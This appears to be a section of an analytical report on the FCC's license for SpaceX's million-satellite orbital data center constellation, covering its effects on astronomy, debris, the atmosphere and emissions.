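Forecasts of a large orbital industry assume that governments will allow one. A company needs a license from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, to operate satellites from the United States. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 for up to one million satellites, which it called a first step toward a civilization "that can harness the Sun's full power", according to a public notice from the FCC (2026). The FCC approved the application on 25 November. Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that five American companies have plans for orbital data centers and only SpaceX has approval so far.

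### The Starmind license

The FCC has allowed SpaceX to operate the satellites at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 km, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*. They will send their data by laser through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and lasers don't use the radio spectrum that the FCC licenses. The FCC also granted two radio bands, 18.8–19.3 GHz for signals to the ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz for signals to the satellites, but only for tracking and controlling satellites in an emergency or when the lasers fail. In these bands, SpaceX must coordinate with other operators, accept interference from them, and immediately stop any signals of its own that cause documented harmful interference. These conditions barely limit how much computing SpaceX can offer, since customers' data would not use the radio bands.

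The license also comes with deadlines:

| Date | Satellites that must be working | Average increase since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year |
| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year |

The first deadline is lenient, falling six years after the date Musk gave for the first launch. By comparison, SpaceX has until December 2031 to finish launching the 7,500 extra Starlink satellites that the FCC approved in January 2026, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites*. The last deadline would be extremely hard to meet. At 30 to 50 satellites per Starship, adding 250,000 a year would take 14 to 23 flights a day, and SpaceX would also have to replace satellites that wore out.

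The authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million satellites, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*. Under its usual rules, the FCC cancels only the unused part of a license when an operator misses a deadline. SpaceX therefore risks little by asking for far more satellites than it ends up building.

The approval is also partial. SpaceX proposed six altitude bands, and the FCC accepted its debris plan only for the two below 600 km, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026). The other four start at 686 km or higher. Before SpaceX can use them, it has to apply for a license change and submit a final plan for disposing of old satellites. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers* assumes almost a million satellites at those higher altitudes, so nearly all of such a fleet would still need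 another approval.

The license gives SpaceX a legal right. In granting it, the FCC considered radio interference, debris and the public interest, but not whether the chips would survive or whether customers would save money. On the day of the decision, the astrophysicist Adam Becker called a million data center satellites "a fantasy" in ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), citing the difficulty of getting rid of heat in a vacuum. The radiator area calculations suggest that the heat is manageable, but the cost estimates support Becker's other objection, that launching all the necessary material would be expensive.

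### Objections and the FCC's answers

Amazon, the satellite communications company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) all asked the FCC to reject the application. Amazon and Viasat have commercial reasons to object. Amazon is building its own satellite internet network and earns much of its profit from data centers on the ground, while Viasat competes with Starlink. The astronomers have no commercial stake, but they do have an interest in protecting telescope observations.

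CircleID reports that the objections concerned interference, crowded orbits, debris and the environment. The FCC addressed interference through the conditions on radio use. On debris, it found that the constellation would operate consistently with its rules, but postponed its decision on disposal at higher altitudes. It dismissed the environmental objections because it has no authority over them, and said that deploying the satellites "serves the public interest". Marcia Smith reports that it also treated the effects on astronomy as outside its jurisdiction.

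The FCC never assessed the effects on the atmosphere and the night sky, so it did not find that they would be small. *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, accused the agency of failing to consider the environment. In March, SpaceX had dismissed such concerns as "baseless fearmongering." The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) quoted that passage and replied that the company had not properly addressed the concerns.

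Who should assess such effects was already in question in July, when the FCC approved a test satellite for Reflect Orbital, a startup that wants to use the satellite's large mirror to light up parts of the Earth at night. Randolph (2026) reports in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* that this ruling left no one responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites. The AAS makes the same complaint about Starmind, arguing that the FCC has to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

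### Effects on telescopes

The best measurements of radio leakage come from LOFAR, a network of low-frequency antennas centered in the Netherlands. Bassa and colleagues (2024), in *Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites*, detected emissions between 40 and 188 MHz, far below the frequencies the satellites use to communicate. The second-generation satellites leaked up to 32 times as strongly as the first generation. Conditions on a satellite's transmitters don't prevent these leaks, which come from its other electronics.

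A Starmind satellite would handle several times as much power as a Starlink v2 mini and carry racks of computers, so it could leak more. This is an inference, since nobody has measured one. Engineers can reduce leakage with shielding and filters, which would probably be much easier to add before hundreds of thousands of satellites are built.

Visible light is easier to estimate. Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Fainter objects have higher magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes is a 100-fold difference in brightness. People can see objects as faint as about magnitude 6 under a dark sky. The International Astronomical Union asks operators to keep satellites at 550 km fainter than magnitude 7, which also limits the damage to telescope images.

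Operators can do a lot to meet this target. *Starlink Generation 2 Mini Satellites* (Mallama et al., 2023) reports an average magnitude of 7.06 for satellites operating in a mode that reduces reflections. They were fainter than the first generation despite being larger. Without such efforts, satellites can be much brighter. *The high optical brightness of the BlueWalker 3 satellite* (Nandakumar et al., 2023) reports that a communications satellite with a 64-square-meter antenna reached magnitude 0.4, making it one of the brightest objects in the night sky.

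The AAS expects the Starmind satellites to be "extremely bright objects". Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives their span as 70 to 75 m. SpaceX's June design had about 600 square meters of solar panels, nearly six times as much as a Starlink v2 mini. If it reflected as little light for its size as the v2 mini does, it would be about magnitude 5.2 at Starlink's altitude and 6.1 at 850 km. Most people would hardly notice one satellite at that brightness, but it would clearly be too bright to meet the astronomers' target. The satellites would be "extremely bright" only if SpaceX limited their reflections less effectively than it has with Starlink.

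The number of satellites is a harder problem to fix than their brightness. If a million satellites were spread evenly around the Earth at 850 km, about 8,000 would be more than 30° above the horizon at any place and time. That is several times the number of stars a person can see in that part of a dark sky. Many of the satellites would be in the Earth's shadow in the middle of the night, but higher satellites stay lit for longer. Near the equator, a satellite directly overhead stays in sunlight until about an hour and a half after sunset if it orbits at 500 km, and about two hours after sunset if it orbits at 1,002 km. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit is rarely in shadow, but its panels face the Sun, so people on the night side would mostly see the backs of them.

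Darker surfaces would not help infrared telescopes. A radiator at 60°C emits most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers, within the range that ground-based infrared telescopes observe. It would glow just as strongly in the Earth's shadow. The AAS also raised this concern, according to GeekRadar. It applies more to orbital data centers than to any earlier constellation because they must shed so much heat.

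### Collisions and debris

Satellites in crossing orbits meet at around 10 km per second. At that speed, a 1 kg fragment has as much energy as 12 kg of TNT, so a collision can turn two satellites into thousands of pieces, each of which can hit something else. In 1978, the NASA scientists Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais showed that above a certain density, collisions would produce debris faster than the thin upper air removed it, so the number of fragments would keep growing even if launches stopped.

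Such a chain reaction would take years or decades, and its severity depends on altitude. At 500 km, air resistance usually brings debris down within several years. At 800 km it can take more than a century, and at 1,000 km about a thousand years. This is why the FCC treats orbits above 600 km differently. KSL reports that SpaceX is lowering the Starlink satellites that orbit at about 550 km to 480 km during 2026. That reduces the risk, but most of Starmind would orbit at higher altitudes, where debris lasts longer.

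Automatic avoidance is SpaceX's main defense against collisions, and it has worked well so far. Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance maneuvers between December 2024 and May 2025, according to SpaceX's report to the FCC. That is about 40 a year for each satellite. The number is high partly because SpaceX is cautious and moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million, while many operators wait until it reaches 1 in 10,000. At the same rate, a million satellites would make 40 million maneuvers a year, more than one every second. The rate would probably rise too, because each satellite would have more neighbors.

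Even very small risks add up in a fleet of this size. If each of a million satellites ignored 100 encounters a year, and each encounter had a 1 in 10 million chance of a collision, the fleet would have about ten collisions a year. SpaceX could use a stricter threshold, but it would need more accurate tracking to avoid too many false alarms.

*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele et al., 2025) calculated that two satellites in low orbit already pass within 1 km of each other more than once a minute. It also estimated that if all satellites suddenly lost the ability to maneuver, for example in a severe solar storm, a collision would happen in less than a week in 2025, compared with several months in 2018. The estimate measures how much time operators would have to regain control, not how soon a collision is expected.

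A satellite that breaks down may no longer be able to avoid collisions. In December 2025, a fault on a Starlink satellite at 418 km cut off communications and released some debris, according to KSL. Dead satellites fall out of such low orbits relatively soon, but those between 686 and 1,002 km would stay up for decades or longer. By a rough estimate, a thousand dead satellites at those heights would have a collision about every 16 months. Ten thousand would have about 76 a year, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of satellites. The estimate assumes that the satellites cross one another's paths at random at 10 km per second, and that two collide when they pass through the same 1,000 square meters. A thousand is only 0.1% of the licensed fleet, so SpaceX would need almost every satellite to work until it left orbit.

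The FCC will require reports twice a year on how many satellites are in orbit, how many have re-entered and how often operators acted to avoid a close approach. These reports should show, well before the fleet is large, whether failures stay rare enough.

### What burns up

Satellites in low orbit normally end by burning up in the atmosphere, and the FCC usually requires this within five years of the end of a mission. Their aluminum turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy et al., 2023) reports metals from burned-up spacecraft in about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles sampled on high-altitude flights in the stratosphere, the layer that contains most of the ozone. The study did not measure any effect on the climate or ozone.

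Maloney and colleagues (2025) simulated the atmospheric effects of satellites releasing 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year, a rate that planned constellations could reach around 2040 even without orbital data centers. In the simulation, the particles built up in the stratosphere at high latitudes. They absorbed and emitted enough radiation to change temperatures high in the atmosphere by up to 1.5 K and weaken the winds that circle Antarctica. The particles' surfaces may also speed up reactions that destroy ozone.

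If SpaceX launched a million tons of satellites a year, as Musk plans, and none stayed in orbit for good, about a million tons would eventually come down each year. Aluminum nearly doubles in weight when it burns, so if aluminum made up 40% of the satellites' mass and all of it burned, they would release about 750,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year, 75 times the amount in the simulation.

The temperature change cannot also be multiplied by 75, which would give more than 100 K. In denser clouds, particles stick together into larger ones, which fall out sooner and interact differently with light. Changes in temperature also alter the winds that carry the particles. Some of a satellite's metal may reach the ground or melt into droplets too large to stay in the air. The effect could therefore grow more slowly than the mass, but ozone chemistry and winds can also change abruptly. The simulation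 gives good reason to study such large amounts before launching them, but almost no basis for predicting their effect.

SpaceX has asked for permission to avoid re-entry by leaving some satellites in higher disposal orbits or sending them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC postponed its decision. Disposal orbits would keep the metal out of the atmosphere but leave it where it could collide with other objects for centuries. Orbit around the Sun would solve both problems, but SpaceX would have to launch the propellant needed to get there. A satellite using an efficient electric thruster, with an exhaust speed of about 25 km per second, would need roughly a quarter of its starting mass as propellant to escape Earth's gravity from an altitude of 850 km.

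### Carbon, water and land

Supporters reply that orbital data centers would spare the Earth other kinds of damage because they need no cooling water, farmland or grid power. US data centers directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate, or about 3.3 billion liters per gigawatt of average power use. Saving that water is an advantage, though operators on the ground can also save water by cooling with air, which takes some extra electricity.

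The comparison of carbon emissions between orbit and the ground depends mainly on how heavy the satellites are and what power they replace. A Starship burns roughly 1,100 tons of methane per launch, which produces about 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide. If it carries 100 tons of satellites, the launch emits 0.4 tons per kilowatt of computing for SpaceX's design and 1.5 tons for Turyshev's heavier one. These launch emissions are far below the roughly 16 tons emitted by running the same kilowatt for five years on average US grid power.

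Ohs and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*. They compared emissions over a computer's whole life, from launch to re-entry, and found that computing in orbit could cause up to ten times the emissions of computing on the ground. Most of the orbital emissions came from launch and re-entry. The simple calculation above leaves out re-entry, spacecraft manufacture, methane leaks, and the soot and water vapor that rockets release high in the atmosphere. It also assumes satellites that carry much more computing per kilogram than any yet flown. Together, the results suggest that computing in orbit could emit less than computing powered by a fossil-fueled grid only if satellites become light and rockets become large and reusable.

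Ground data centers can use clean power too. Solar electricity on the ground causes about 0.04 kg of carbon dioxide emissions per kilowatt-hour, including manufacturing, or 1.8 tons per kilowatt over five years. That is about the same as the emissions from launch alone for Turyshev's satellites.

### How large the limits would let the fleet grow

Several of these limits would keep orbital computing far below a 99.999% share. The table assumes 20 GW of computing on the ground. For limits on the number of satellites, it assumes 100 kW per satellite. For limits on mass, it assumes 70 kW per ton and a five-year life.

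| Limit | Satellites or mass allowed | Computing in orbit | Share in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole Starmind license | 1 million satellites | 100 GW | 83% |
| Two dawn-dusk layers below 600 km, with 50 km between satellites | 82,000 satellites | 8 GW | 29% |
| Starship launches that US agencies had cleared by early 2026, at 100 tons each | 14,500 tons a year | 5 GW | 20% |
| 10,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year | 13,000 tons a year | 5 GW | 19% |

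The third row comes from environmental reviews that allow up to 25 Starship launches a year in Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. These limits matter more in the near term than the FCC's license, but agencies can raise them. The Federal Aviation Administration raised the Texas limit from five to 25 in 2025. The FCC could also accept a debris plan for higher orbits or approve another million satellites, and other countries could license their own fleets.

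The limit in the last row is the amount that Maloney and colleagues modeled, not a legal limit. It may still be the hardest to get around, because governments can change permits but not atmospheric chemistry. Building satellites with less aluminum and making them last longer would help. But at Musk's 10 kg per kilowatt, a 99.999% share would mean 4 billion tons of worn-out satellites every year, and no plausible change in materials would make it acceptable to burn that much in the atmosphere. The computers would have to be far from the Earth, where they would never re-enter and would have much more room to avoid collisions.
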